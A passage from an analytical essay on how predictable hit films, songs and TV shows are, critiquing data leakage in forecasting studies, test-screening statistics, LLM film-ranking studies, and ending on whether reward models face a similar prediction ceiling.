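The second game, Guess of Guesses, covered films more than six months from release. Players would not want to wait that long for a prize, so they tried to guess the median of everyone's guesses, which let the organisers pay the winners at once. These forecasts had an R² of almost 0.7 with actual box-office results. This is the strongest evidence here that revenue is partly predictable long before release, because players had no early ticket sales to use. But the R² comes from a line fitted after the results were known, which corrects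 for consistent errors. If players had guessed twice the true revenue for every film, R² would still be 1. By that stage, players could also use information about a film's cast, budget and distributor that would not exist for an unsold script.

### Web searches and opening weekends

In the last few weeks before release, forecasters can measure public interest directly. In 2010, Goel, Hofman and Lahaie, working with David Pennock and Duncan Watts of the Music Lab, tested whether web searches for a film could predict its opening-weekend revenue. Goel explains in *What Can Search Predict?*, on Messy Matters, that they wanted to predict sales days or weeks ahead, while earlier work had mostly used searches to estimate what was already happening. The researchers concluded that searches are useful for predicting the near future when other data are missing or when small improvements matter. When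 they re-examined flu forecasts, they found that adding search data only modestly improved a simple model based on past flu levels.

A 2013 Google study, quoted in Barshad's *Nobody Knows Anything, Except Google, Which Can Predict Box Office*, found that a film with 250,000 more searches than a similar film in the week before release was likely to earn up to $4.3 million more on its opening weekend. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't tell us the usual size of the error. Google sells advertising beside search results and used the study to urge studios to keep a presence there.

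Search data is available before release, but only shortly before. By then the studio has made the film and planned its campaign, and some of the searches are a response to its own advertising. A forecast at this stage can help a cinema decide how many screens to give a film, but it comes too late to help a producer choose a script.

Once a film has opened, its first-week revenue is a strong clue to its total but still leaves a wide range of possible totals. In De Vany and Walls's data, films earned about 35% of their total in the first week on average, with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. If a film earns $10 million in its first week and that is 35% of its total, it will finish with about $29 million. If the share is 62%, one standard deviation higher, the total is about $16 million, and if it is 8%, one standard deviation lower, the total is $125 million.

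The number of screens narrows this range, because films that open in a few cinemas have more room to grow. *Waterworld* opened on more than 2,000 screens and was down to 500 by its tenth week. *Home Alone* opened on just over 1,000, reached more than 2,000 in its eighth week and earned nearly four times as much. De Vany and Walls also found that the pseudo-R² of their hit model rose from 0.30 to 0.43 when they added whether a film had opened on at least 2,000 screens and whether it had lasted at least ten weeks. Knowing whether a film lasted ten weeks helps explain hits, but most of the revenue has usually come in by then.

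### Recent scores and the data behind them

Newer studies report higher scores, some of which depend on information from after the release. Jalili Torkamani, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Impact of Release Season and Production Budget on Movie Revenue*, used 10,895 films from TMDB, an online film database. They trained their models on 80% of the films and tested them on the rest. A single decision tree had an R² of 0.40 and a typical error of $127 million, while a random forest had an R² of 0.65 and a typical error of $97 million. These figures imply that predicting the average revenue for every film would give an error of about $164 million.

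Of the nine inputs, budget had the largest effect on the random forest's predictions, shifting them by about $52 million on average. The next two were the film's TMDB popularity score, at about $25 million, and its audience rating, at about $10 million. Genre and running time had little effect, and the release date had almost none.

The popularity score includes information from after a film's release, although the researchers call it "pre-release". TMDB's *Popularity & Trending* describes it as a "lifetime" score based on users' votes, page views, favourites and watchlists, and the data come from a 2024 collection that includes films many decades old. People look up and rate a film because it was a hit, so the score partly records the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. Audience ratings have the same problem. Neither 0.40 nor 0.65 therefore measures how well a studio could forecast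 revenue before release. A fair test would use only the budget and other facts fixed in advance, and the model would probably score lower.

*Predicting Movie Success with Multi-Task Learning* (Xie, 2025) reports an even higher R² of 0.95 for opening-weekend revenue. The model used 5,840 films and about 300,000 IMDb audience reviews, which a GPT model scored for emotion. A forecast made before release can only use data from before the opening weekend, but most audiences write their reviews after seeing the film. This data leakage makes the 0.95 useless as a measure of forecasting before release. Xie says that the study avoids looking into the future because all the data describe past events, but this only means that the data predate the study. Removing the review scores and a related measure of how news of a film spreads nearly doubled the model's average error.

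### Language models as film forecasters

The same problem is harder to see with a language model, because its training data may include reports of a film's success. The model can then do well in a test on old films by recalling how they performed instead of predicting it. *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs* (Agah, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study at the media company Comcast, avoided this by using films released 6 to 12 months after its models' training data ended. The researchers gave Meta's Llama models lists of newly released films with descriptions and asked them to rank the films by how popular they would become on Comcast's platform.

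The baseline was a simpler program that compared each film's description with those of the 100 most popular titles in the weeks before its release. This baseline picked the most popular film twice as often as random ordering did. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, picked the most popular film 28% more often than the baseline and found 31% more of the top three films. It needed detailed information to beat the baseline. It picked the top film 80% less often than the baseline when given only the genres, and 17% less often when the cast, crew and awards were left out. The smallest model did much worse with the full description than with a plot summary alone.

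These results show that a film's description contains some information about its later popularity, but not how much, because Agah and colleagues report only percentage improvements. A model that beats random ordering by a factor of 2.5 could be right 25% of the time on lists of ten films but only 5% of the time on lists of 50. It is also easier for a film to become popular on a platform than to sell cinema tickets, since subscribers can try another film without paying again. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of the Llama models and might do better.

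A studio would also have to ask a language model for a sales forecast rather than for the script it prefers. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models chose between films that critics admired but few people saw and commercial hits that critics ignored. All eight favoured the acclaimed films, choosing them in 66% to 88% of the pairs. *Pather Panchali*, a 1955 Indian drama, was among their favourites, while *Cars 2* and *The Angry Birds Movie* were near the bottom. A model with these preferences might still forecast ticket sales well if asked to, but the script it prefers could become a film that gets excellent reviews and sells few tickets.

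## Forecasting hit songs

A record label choosing a single has an advantage over a film studio choosing a script, because the recording already exists and the label can play it to listeners or analyse it with software. Researchers in a field called *hit song science* have tried to use listeners' reactions and software analysis to forecast which songs will become popular.

Forecasters measure a song's popularity most simply by whether it enters a chart such as the Billboard Hot 100, which combines streaming, radio play and sales in the United States. They also use its highest chart position, the number of weeks it stays in the chart, and its plays on a streaming service. To make predictions, they can use software that describes a recording's tempo, loudness and timbre, and estimates less exact qualities such as how sad or danceable it is. They may add the lyrics, the artist's past success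 or the song's first plays. A forecast that uses first plays is an early-signal prediction. Researchers now build similar models for AI-generated music, as in *APEX* (2026).

### Choosing the songs that failed

Researchers testing a forecast of hits also need songs that were not hits, and which songs they choose can matter as much as the method. *Novel Datasets for Evaluating Song Popularity Prediction Tasks*, by Vötter, Mayerl and colleagues, describes several approaches. One team compared songs that reached the top five in Britain with songs that peaked between 30 and 40. All of these songs were successful, so they may sound much alike. Another team compared hits with other songs by the same artists, which prevents a model from succeeding just by recognising a famous singer.

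Vötter and colleagues drew their non-hits at random from a large music collection. That makes the task easier, because a random sample can include jazz and classical pieces that were never likely to chart. A model can then score well by recognising genres, even if it can't tell which of two pop songs will succeed. Comparing extremes also makes prediction easier than it usually is for a label. *Modelling song popularity as a contagious process* describes a study that found clear differences in instrumentation between number-one hits and songs that never rose above 90th place.

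The proportion of hits also affects how a model's accuracy should be interpreted. *Beyond the Hook* (Mountzouris, 2025) reviews a study of 7,556 songs, of which 254 entered the Billboard chart. The best model classified 96.8% of the songs correctly, but someone who predicted that every song would fail would have been right for 96.6% of them. The model found only 22% of the hits.

### Early tests of sound

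Pachet and Roy (2008), in *Hit Song Science is Not yet a Science*, tested whether hit songs can be predicted, at a time when companies were already selling advice based on the idea that they can. Pachet and Roy used 32,978 songs from a commercial database whose staff had listened to every song in full and labeled attributes such as language, instruments and mood. Three of the 632 labels recorded whether a song's popularity was low, medium or high.

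The researchers trained the same type of classifier on three sets of inputs: 98 general measurements of the sound, 98 measurements that Sony had developed for popular music, and the 629 human labels that did not concern popularity. They then tested each classifier on songs they had kept out of training.

Their score combines *precision*, the share of songs given a label that deserved it, with *recall*, the share of songs deserving the label that received it:

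F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated F once for the songs with a label and once for the songs without it, and reported the lower figure. In percentages, the results were:

| Popularity | General sound | Sony's measurements | Human labels | Letters in the title | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 | 35 | 41 | 32 | 27 |
| Medium | 36 | 34 | 37 | 28 | 22 |
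| High | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The letters column comes from a deliberately silly test in which the classifier used only how often each letter appeared in a song's title. It still beat random guessing by five or six points for low and medium popularity. The sound measurements beat the letters by only three to eight points. The method could learn other subjective qualities, though. Sony's measurements scored 48 at identifying nostalgic songs, compared with 6 for random guessing.

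Pachet and Roy concluded that a classifier could not learn popularity from these inputs, though they accepted that better descriptions of the music might work. Their conclusion is fair for highly popular songs, although so few songs had that label that the test was hard. The sound seems to have contained a little information about the other two labels.

Later studies found modest success. *Music Popularity* (2018) reports using a song's sound to predict eight measures of chart success significantly better than chance. With 7,736 songs, half of them hits, Vötter and colleagues' best model separated charting songs from random non-charting ones 71.5% of the time. Their best models correctly predicted whether a song had more or fewer plays than the median on the music site Last.fm about 66% of the time. A larger collection of 73,482 songs gave almost the same result.

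### How much fame adds

*Musical trends and predictability of success in contemporary songs* (Interiano, Kazemi and colleagues, 2018) compared how well sound and the artist's fame predicted success for the same songs. The researchers collected more than 500,000 songs released in Britain between 1985 and 2015 and counted a song as successful if it entered the top 100. Software had described each song by 18 qualities, including its mood, genre, danceability and whether the singer was male or female.

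The researchers trained random forests on songs from earlier years and tested them on 526 songs that charted in 2014 and 526 that didn't. Using sound alone, the predictions were about 74% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding whether the artist had charted in the previous five years raised accuracy to about 86%. Extending the training data back to 1985 lowered the accuracy from sound alone to about 70%, which suggests that musical fashions change quickly.

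The artist's fame alone would have predicted hits almost as well as the combined model. Depending on the year, 51% to 68% of charting songs came from artists with a recent hit, compared with at most 2% of non-charting songs. A rule that predicted a hit for every song by these artists and for no others would therefore be right roughly 75% to 84% of the time on a balanced test. An author's past success similarly dominated the retweet forecasts.

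An artist's past success may predict future success because the artist is good, has loyal fans or gets more promotion, but it can't help a label choose between two unknown singers.

Most of the songs picked by a model with 74% accuracy on a balanced test would not chart, because fewer than 4% of the songs in the 2014 data did. Suppose a label has 1,000 songs, of which 37 will chart, and the model is right about 74% of the hits and 74% of the rest. It will pick about 27 future hits and 250 songs that won't chart, so about one pick in ten will be a hit. That is still nearly three times as good as picking at random, and could help a label decide which recordings to hear first.

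Promotion may also explain some of the 74%. The non-charting songs included album tracks, which labels often don't promote as singles. If singles and album tracks sound different, a model can learn which songs labels chose to promote without learning what the public likes.

### The claim of 97% accuracy from heartbeats

Other researchers have measured listeners' responses instead of the songs themselves. In *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning*, Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak (2023) had 33 people listen to 24 songs while wearing heart sensors. A streaming service had chosen the songs and classed 13 as hits, with more than 700,000 streams each, and 11 as flops. All the songs were already out, so the researchers were classifying known results, not forecasting new ones.

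A commercial platform converted the heart data into a score called *immersion*, which is meant to reflect attention and emotion. Zak co-founded the company that sells the platform. The paper lists the company as one of his affiliations but declares no conflict of interest. In Scientific American's *Can Your Body’s Response to Music Predict Hit Songs?*, the neuroscientist Stefan Koelsch says the immersion measure needs further validation.

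The researchers averaged the data across listeners and gave a simple statistical model two numbers for each song, its mean immersion and a measure of its least immersive moments. The model classified 70% of the songs correctly, while calling every song a hit would have been right 54% of the time.

The researchers wanted to try more flexible models, but 24 songs were too few to train them, so they used software to generate 10,000 synthetic cases that imitated the patterns in the real data. They trained a combination of models on half of these cases and tested it on the other half, where it was right 97% of the time.

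This result comes from *data leakage*, an error that lets information about the test answers into a model's training or inputs. The researchers generated 10,000 cases from 24 real songs, or about 400 per song. Many of these cases had nearly the same measurements as a real song and the same label of "hit" or "flop". When the researchers split the cases at random into training and test halves, imitations of the same song went into both.

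The combined model relied almost entirely on a nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a test case by finding the three most similar training cases and taking the majority label. Those three are likely to be imitations of the same song, so the method can label the case correctly without learning anything that hits have in common.

If someone had instead labelled the 24 songs by tossing a coin, the labels would have had nothing to do with listeners' heartbeats, and no method could have predicted the label of a 25th song better than chance. The same procedure could still have scored close to 100%, because imitations of the same song would have had the same label in both halves.

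Merritt and colleagues ran two more checks, but neither could reveal the problem. Their model classified 23 of the 24 real songs correctly, but they had trained it on imitations of those songs. They also divided the synthetic data into ten parts and tested the model on each part in turn, but every part could contain imitations of the same songs.

The safe order is to set some real songs aside for testing first, then generate synthetic cases only from the rest. When researchers at Princeton University corrected the order, they found accuracy was little better than random. They also showed that a model could reach 100% accuracy on the synthetic data.

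Heartbeats could still contain useful information despite the corrected result. With only 24 songs, even a proper test has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so it could easily miss a moderately useful signal. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside songs to test their model on and that it might have overfitted.

### Brain scans and later sales

*A neural predictor of cultural popularity* (Berns and Moore, 2011) had a better design for forecasting, because the researchers measured listeners' responses first and collected sales figures years later. They reused brain scans of 27 adolescents from an earlier study of social influence. The songs were 120 recordings by little-known artists, downloaded from MySpace in late 2006. Each participant heard 15-second clips of 60 songs from their three favourite genres and rated how much they liked them.

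Sales figures up to May 2010 were available for 87 of the songs. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, had a correlation of 0.32 with the logarithm of sales (R² of about 0.10). Without one extreme song, the correlation was 0.27 (R² of about 0.07). The participants' average rating of a song had a correlation of 0.11 with its sales, which was not statistically significant.

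With 87 songs, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2, so scanning people may be no better a predictor than asking them. Some songs also had as few as three listeners, which makes both measures unreliable.

When Berns and Moore defined hits as songs that sold at least 15,000 copies, their model labeled 30% of the hits and 20% of the non-hits as hits, which is a small difference. They report no test on songs they had not used to fit the model.

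Merritt and colleagues also found that people's stated liking for songs didn't predict success. Among songs that participants didn't already know, hits received an average rating of 4.49 out of 10 and flops 4.48. In both studies, a small group's average rating was almost unrelated to popularity. The choices of the Music Lab's much larger independent groups predicted success in its markets far better. The weak results from 27 and 33 listeners may partly reflect the small samples, and real sales also depend on advertising and social influence.

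### Recent claims from Spotify data

Several 2025 papers report accuracies of 90% or more using Spotify data. Their datasets contain far more than 24 songs, but large datasets can also have data leakage.

Cabansag and Ntegeka (2025), in *Prediction of Spotify Chart Success Using Audio and Streaming Features*, used the daily US Top 200 charts from 2024 to predict whether a song would peak in the top 10, between 11th and 50th, or lower. Their best models were right about 97% of the time. However, the inputs included the song's peak rank, which determines the category being predicted, and its streams and previous rank, which would not exist before release.

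They then removed these inputs and the number of days on the chart, and reported an accuracy of 89% from sound alone, compared with 75% from always choosing the largest group. This gap may not show that sound matters, because the number of songs suggests another explanation. The paper reports 14,639 unique songs, with 732 in the top group and 2,928 in the middle one. A leap year of daily charts has 366 × 200, or 73,200, entries, and one fifth of them is 14,640. One fifth of the top-10 entries is exactly 732, and one fifth of the entries from 11th to 50th is exactly 2,928.

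Cabansag and Ntegeka tested on one fifth of their data, so these figures look like counts of daily chart entries in the test set rather than songs. If so, a song's Monday entry could be in the training data and its Tuesday entry in the test set. Its exact length, tempo and loudness would identify it, and the model could infer its rank from the other days. They describe keeping one entry per song, but unique songs seem unlikely to produce these totals by chance.

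A model can also score unfairly well by recognising the artist. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Style Diffusion Through Era Classification* (2026) avoids this in a related task by keeping all songs by an artist and any collaborators on the same side of the train-test split. Falah, Yousefimehr and Ghatee (2025), in *Predicting Music Track Popularity by Convolutional Neural Networks*, also separated artists. They used 1,967 songs by 100 leading artists and reported an F-score of about 0.98 for identifying popular songs.

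The precision, recall and accuracy reported with this score are consistent only if about 96% of the test songs counted as popular. A rule that called every song popular would therefore also have an F score of about 0.98. When the model predicted Spotify's popularity score, which runs from 0 to 100, its average error was 9.5 points. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, predicting the average for every song would give an error of about 9.3 points.

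Mountzouris reports 90% accuracy at separating 3,590 songs that entered the Billboard Hot 100 from the same number that didn't. Spotify's popularity score, which reflects recent streaming, was again by far the most important input. Some of the songs date back to 1985, so the score can reflect listening decades after a song charted. Film forecasts that used the TMDB popularity score had the same problem. Mountzouris gives no result for predictions from sound alone, but found that charting and non-charting songs overlapped heavily on most musical qualities.

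Splitting songs at random can also let a model learn from the future. It might train on songs from late 2024 and then predict the success of one from early 2024, using information about later fashions that nobody had at the time. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) notes that most studies of how posts spread online use random splits, and gives a simple example in which a time-ordered split changes the conclusion.

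### What sound alone predicts

Among studies that exclude early plays and repeated songs, the best-supported figures for predicting hits from sound alone are 74% from Interiano and colleagues and 71.5% from Vötter and colleagues. Interiano and colleagues tested their models on a later year, while Vötter and colleagues kept only one record per song but mixed years together. Neither team reports keeping artists separate between training and test data. Mountzouris cites 87.7% from a study that drew on 1.8 million releases, but that model also used the release date, and most songs in such a large catalogue may be easy to tell apart from hits.

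Genre probably accounts for some of this success. Interiano and colleagues found that dance and pop songs were the most likely to chart, while classical and jazz pieces rarely did. Some differences remained within genres. For example, charting pop songs were more danceable than other pop songs. But the researchers did not report how accurately they could predict success within a genre. By contrast, the data scientist Hoda Khalil told Scientific American that her team had found no significant correlations between acoustic features and popularity in more than 600,000 songs.

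No study therefore settles how well sound predicts which of two similar songs by unknown artists will succeed. A fair test would compare new singles of the same genre with similar promotion, avoid splitting an artist's songs between the training and test data, and train only on earlier years. If the forecasts still failed, the reason might be luck or a poor description of the music. "Danceability" and "valence" leave out most of what a listener hears, and a model that used the full recording might do better.

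## Test screenings: predicting a public from a small audience

A film studio can show its film to a few hundred people and ask what they think, instead of relying on a software description. Previews of unfinished films are almost as old as cinema, but Joseph Farrell turned them into systematic market research after founding National Research Group (NRG) in 1978. According to the Los Angeles Times obituary *Joseph Farrell dies at 76; introduced market testing to Hollywood* (2011), all the major studios used NRG's confidential reports to plan their marketing and to change their films.

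Much of what outsiders know about test screenings comes from the book *Audience-ology* and interviews with its author, Kevin Goetz, who started at NRG and now runs the testing company Screen Engine/ASI. By his count, he has tested more than 7,000 films at over 20,000 screenings, or about three per film. Because he sells these tests, his account of how they work is more reliable than his claims about their value.

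### From the invitation to the score

The studio and the testing company first agree on an audience, such as 60% women and 40% men with a certain mix of ages. As Goetz explains in Maytum's interview *Taste Test* (2022), recruits may also need to have seen and enjoyed at least three of 12 listed films. This keeps out "rejectors", people who would never choose this kind of film. Recruiters usually give only a generic description of the film, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Defining the Audience*. To fill 300 seats, the company needs about 1,400 people to confirm they will come.

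After the film, viewers fill in a questionnaire about their favourite scenes, the ending and anything that confused them. The most important results are the share of viewers who rate the film "excellent" or "very good", which researchers call the *top-two-box* score, and the share who would recommend it to a friend.

Published accounts differ on how to calculate the second score. HowStuffWorks' *How Audience Testing Works* counts only viewers who would "definitely" recommend the film, while Maytum's article also counts those who "probably" would. If 60% of an audience answers "definitely" and 25% answers "probably", the film scores 60 by one rule and 85 by the other. Leaked scores are therefore hard to interpret. In 1994, sources told the Los Angeles Times that a new *Star Trek* film had scored "close to 80%", which could be excellent or ordinary depending on the rule.

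About 20 viewers then stay for a focus group. In *The Art of Audience Test Screening Focus Groups in the Filmmaking Process*, a podcast episode by Goetz, Hayman and colleagues, Goetz explains that his staff talk to about 30 people before the film and look for those who are talkative, articulate and enthusiastic about films. The chosen viewers move to the front two rows, and a moderator questions them for up to half an hour while the filmmakers and executives listen from behind. Goetz thinks the most useful question is why someone who rated the film "very good" did not rate it "excellent".

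A focus group can explain a test-screening score but is a poor way to estimate one, because its members are few and hand-picked and hear each other's answers. The moderator Terri Cavanaugh recalls a horror fan who took over her group and told the executives not to change anything.

Finally, the testing company compares the film's results with those of earlier films, known as "comps" (Marich, 2025, *Dialing In Fickle Film Audiences*). A score of 60 means little until a studio knows what similar films scored and how they later performed.

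### How much 300 viewers can tell a studio

If 300 viewers were a random sample of the film's public, the margin of error would depend only on the score and the number of viewers:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of viewers who would recommend the film and n is the number of viewers. The factor of 1.96 gives a range that contains the true share in about 95% of samples. For a score of 60% from 300 people, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300), or about 6 percentage points. Halving the margin would take 1,200 people. When a studio compares two cuts of a film at separate screenings of 300 people each, both scores contain sampling error, so the margin for the difference is about 8 points.

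Viewers' scores at a test screening are not entirely independent. Viewers fill in the questionnaire by themselves, but only after hearing everyone else laugh, gasp or shift in their seats. Many also come with a friend, and friends tend to have similar tastes. An NRG invitation to the comedy *Raising Helen*, quoted by Jim Hill Media, applied the audience criteria to "you and your guest".

Suppose the mood of the room shifts the score with a standard deviation of 5 points. The margin of error for one screening of 300 people then grows from 6 points to about 11. Seating 600 people in the same room barely reduces it, because they all share the same mood. Splitting the 600 between two rooms reduces it to about 8. As in the Music Lab, a group of people who influence one another provides fewer independent observations than it has members.

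Selection is a separate problem, because a larger sample drawn in the same way is just as biased. Only about one in five of the people who confirm turn up. If 60% of those who attend would recommend the film, but only 45% of those who stayed away would have, the true figure for all 1,400 who confirmed is about 48%, and the test overstates it by about 12 points. Those who attend also pay nothing, and Goetz and his moderators agree that viewers arrive wanting to like the film.

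This bias matters less if the studio wants to know how ticket buyers will react, because they are also unusually keen on the film. But ticket buyers have seen the advertising and paid for their seats, so they may expect more than test viewers do. They also see a different film if the studio tested an early cut and then changed it.

Comparing the score with those of earlier films removes any bias that affects all of them equally. If every test audience is 12 points too generous, a film that beats the norm by 10 points is still 10 points better liked than usual. The correction fails when the bias varies from film to film. Goetz observes that films of mixed genre, such as *The War of the Roses*, often test poorly. The norm is also least useful for unusual films because they have few close comparisons, though these may be the films for which a studio most needs it.

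### From liking a film to buying a ticket

Even a perfect measure of how much viewers like a film doesn't show how many people will want to see it. Goetz calls the public's response to a film's premise its *marketability* and the response to the film itself its *playability*, according to a review of his book in The Tangential (2021). In the Music Lab, marketability corresponds to playing a song and playability to downloading it. A test audience has already agreed to watch, so its score mostly measures playability.

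Goetz counts how many invitations it takes to fill one seat at a test screening, and says this often indicates how hard it will be to sell tickets. Studios also use *tracking*, which surveys the wider public about coming films, but it can miss badly. *The Inexact Science of Box Office Projections* (The New York Times, 2024) reports that in the summer of 2024, *The Fall Guy* and *Furiosa* opened below expectations while *Twisters* far exceeded them.

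*MOVIEMOD* (Eliashberg, Jonker and Sawhney, 2000) was an attempt to forecast a film's revenue from the reactions of a small audience. The model divides the public into groups and estimates how people move between them. Everyone starts undecided. Advertising and news turn some people into "considerers", who are willing to see the film, and others into "rejecters". Considerers who see it become positive or negative "spreaders", who tell others about it until they lose interest and become inactive.

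The researchers estimated these movements from a three-hour session. Participants answered questions about their cinema habits, saw promotional material, watched the film and then said what they would tell others about it. One question asked how many weeks they usually keep talking about a film. The researchers turned each answer into a number of weeks and used the average as the length of time a spreader stays active.

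Participants also reported which of about 30 recent films they had seen, so that the results could be scaled up to a whole country. The share of participants who had seen each film correlated with its national audience or revenue, with an R² of 0.94 in the United States and 0.77 in the Netherlands. These figures show that the participants' past choices resembled their country's, but they do not measure how accurately the model forecasts a new film.

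The researchers tested the forecasts on two films, with results reported by Knowledge at Wharton:

| Film | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Groundhog Day*, United States | $69.4 million | $70.8 million | 2% |
| *Shadow Conspiracy*, Netherlands | 19,352 visitors | 18,612 visitors | 4% |

The forecasts used no sales data. The second was much more accurate than the usual Dutch method of extrapolating from American revenue, which would have missed by 60%. But two films are too few to establish a typical error, because a method that comes within 5% only half the time would do so for both films a quarter of the time.

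The prediction for *Groundhog Day* was also more accurate than its sample of 140 people could reliably support. A share of 60% in a sample that size has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, or 7% of the share. If revenue rises in proportion to that share, even a perfect model would come within 2% of actual revenue less than a quarter of the time. The model's inputs were rough too. In the Dutch study, questions meant to measure the same aspect of word of mouth had an average correlation of only 0.27.

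Eliashberg and colleagues also credit the model with raising the Dutch film's revenue by almost 50%. The model first predicted 13,170 visitors under the distributor's original advertising plan, and the distributor then adopted a stronger plan. Since nobody ran the original plan, the increase is a difference between two forecasts, and only the forecast for the stronger plan could be compared with actual attendance. The film might also have drawn 18,000 people under the original plan.

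### The records that would settle the question

Studios treat screening scores as confidential, and the Los Angeles Times' *Test Screenings* describes how they struggle to keep results off the internet. Outsiders therefore can't compare scores with revenue across many films to learn how often high-scoring films fail, or whether a score improves on a forecast based on budget and cast. Anyone with the scores and revenue for the 7,000 films that Goetz has tested could estimate the correlation to within about 0.02.

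Secrecy also makes it hard to check the scores. In 1993, the Wall Street Journal reported allegations that NRG had doctored figures to please clients, packed focus groups with people who liked the film and filled in some questionnaires itself. Farrell called the charges "totally false", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRG Chief Fights Back* (1993). He argued that tampering would be counterproductive because clients eventually compare his data with the box office. A competitor replied that Farrell could clear his name by opening his books to an independent audit.

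A correlation between test scores and revenue would still need careful interpretation, because studios act on the scores. If a studio spends more on advertising a film that tested well, the score helps cause the success it appears to predict. If the studio fixes films that tested badly, they will earn more than their first scores suggested, which makes the early tests look less accurate than they were.

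There is little public evidence, and it conflicts. In *Should I Keep Posting Early Test Screening Reactions?*, Ruimy (2025) notes that *Sinners* and *Hamnet* drew mixed reactions at previews before wider audiences praised them. Those reactions came from viewers who chose to talk, and may not match the average score. According to Audience360's *Kevin Goetz on The Bulwark Podcast*, Goetz said in 2026 that most of that year's best picture nominees had tested better than one might expect. He gave no figures, and a list of admired films can't show how many films with equally high scores disappointed.

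CinemaScore, which polls audiences on opening night and publishes its grades, offers a rough comparison with test screenings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High marks*, most of the revenue forecasts that its founder, Ed Mintz, based on audience satisfaction were roughly right. But he expected *Taken* to earn $70 million and it earned $145 million, and he expected *Fast & Furious* to earn $180 million and it earned $155 million. His audiences had paid to see the finished film, so a studio testing an early cut on invited guests should probably expect larger errors.

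Recordings of viewers' eye movements and brain activity may add information to what they report. A study presented by NMSBA, a neuromarketing association, used these recordings from a small group to explain 73% of the variation in films' box-office sales at their premieres. This result doesn't validate the questionnaires, which measure what people say they would do.

### What a changed ending can prove

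The best-known success of test screening is the 1987 thriller *Fatal Attraction*. Glenn Close plays a woman who torments a married man after their affair, and in the original ending she kills herself. Test audiences wanted to see her punished. The studio filmed a new ending over the objections of Close and the director, Adrian Lyne. Goetz told Maytum that the film's test score rose by 25 points.

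That rise is too large to be sampling error. It also exceeds the margin of error for comparing two screenings, which would be about 16 points if the mood of each room shifted its score as much as in the earlier example. If the two audiences were similar, the rise is good evidence that test viewers preferred the new ending.

Goetz goes further and says the change turned a film that would have earned $50 million to $75 million into one that earned hundreds of millions. The evidence for this is much weaker, because nobody released the original version. The film also had famous actors and a controversial subject, and it might have been a hit with either ending. Goetz says he chose the examples in his book because they best illustrated his points, so they are not a fair sample of re-edited films.

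Smaller improvements are harder to interpret. Marich retells Goetz's account of *Hope Floats* (1998), in which women at the first test found Sandra Bullock's character unsympathetic because she seemed indifferent to her mother's death. The filmmakers added a scene of her sobbing into one of her mother's dresses, and the film "played considerably stronger" at the next test. The scene may well have helped, but studios re-edit films that test badly, and some of those films were unlucky in their first audience. If a film that would average 60 across many audiences gets a 52 from an unusually harsh one, its next score will probably be higher even if the editor changes nothing.

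A studio could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning viewers to the old and new cuts and repeating the comparison in several rooms. This would show which version test audiences like better. The studio would have to release both in comparable cities to learn which one earns more.

The pilot of *Seinfeld* is the standard example of a test screening that failed to predict the public's response. In 1989, NBC recruited 400 households by telephone, showed them the programme at home on unused cable channels and called them for their reactions. Viewers at home weren't influenced by a crowd, although members of a household could still influence each other. Battaglio recounts in *The Research Memo That Almost Killed Seinfeld* that viewers found the everyday scenes dull and disliked the supporting characters. NBC's researchers rated the pilot "weak", and the network left it off its autumn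 schedule.

One executive, Rick Ludwin, gave up a Bob Hope special to pay for four more episodes. The series returned in May 1990, took another three years to reach the top five, and has since earned $4 billion.

The test may still have accurately measured what viewers thought of the pilot. Looper's *NBC Stuck By Seinfeld After Its Disastrous Test Screenings* points out that the pilot had no Elaine, one of the four main characters in the later series, and that George was more confident than he later became. Audiences also had years to get used to an unfamiliar kind of comedy. The case shows that a series can succeed after a poor pilot test, but not that viewers in 1989 liked the pilot more than they said.

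It also doesn't show how often such tests mislead. Preston Beckman, who ran NBC's ratings research at the time, told Battaglio that poorly tested shows often got on the air but very rarely became big hits. This alone doesn't show that the tests worked, because big hits are rare among all new shows and most NBC pilots were rated "weak". We would also need to know how often pilots that tested well became big hits. Even that comparison would be unfair if the network gave those shows better time slots and more patience. To measure how well the tests predicted success, NBC would have had to air some pilots chosen at random and give them all the same chance to find an audience.

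## How accurate a reward model can be when raters judge alone

A reward model resembles a test screening, because it uses the verdicts of a few people to estimate what many others will approve of. If luck decides part of what becomes popular, a reward model might seem to face the same limit as a film studio. The argument has three premises:

1. When people can see each other's choices, an item's popularity has a prediction ceiling below perfect accuracy.
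2. Approval of AI outputs arises in the same way as popularity in such a market.
3. Reward models predict that approval.

If all three claims are true, better data and larger models can't make a reward model more accurate than the limit set by markets allows. The Music Lab supports the claim about popularity, at least for forecasts made before people start choosing. Reward models trained on human preference pairs predict a kind of approval, but it is an average verdict rather than popularity. The weak claim is that this approval and popularity arise in the same way.

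A rater who compares two poems about a goldfish has both on her screen. She doesn't have to pick what to read from a long list, which is the step where download counts had most of their effect in the Music Lab. She also can't see how anyone else voted, so one rater's careless choice doesn't affect the next rater's.

Chance variation therefore averages out instead of growing. If 60% of all possible raters prefer the first poem, the share in a random sample of 100 will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and the share in a sample of 10,000 by about half a point. In the simulated song market of Krumme and colleagues, by contrast, visible counts preserved most of the unpredictability even when the market was much larger.

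The argument from markets does not apply to raters who judge alone. Even if they learned what to like from what was already popular, their tastes exist before the comparison begins, and a developer can measure them by asking more raters. The argument may still apply to labels that come from public votes.

### What raters can still have in common

Raters who never meet still read the same instructions, and the same developer chooses them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the choices a developer has to make, such as whether to check raters' answers against its own "gold" answers and whether to drop raters who give too many unexpected responses. Dropping them raises agreement among the rest, even if the remaining raters represent the public less well.

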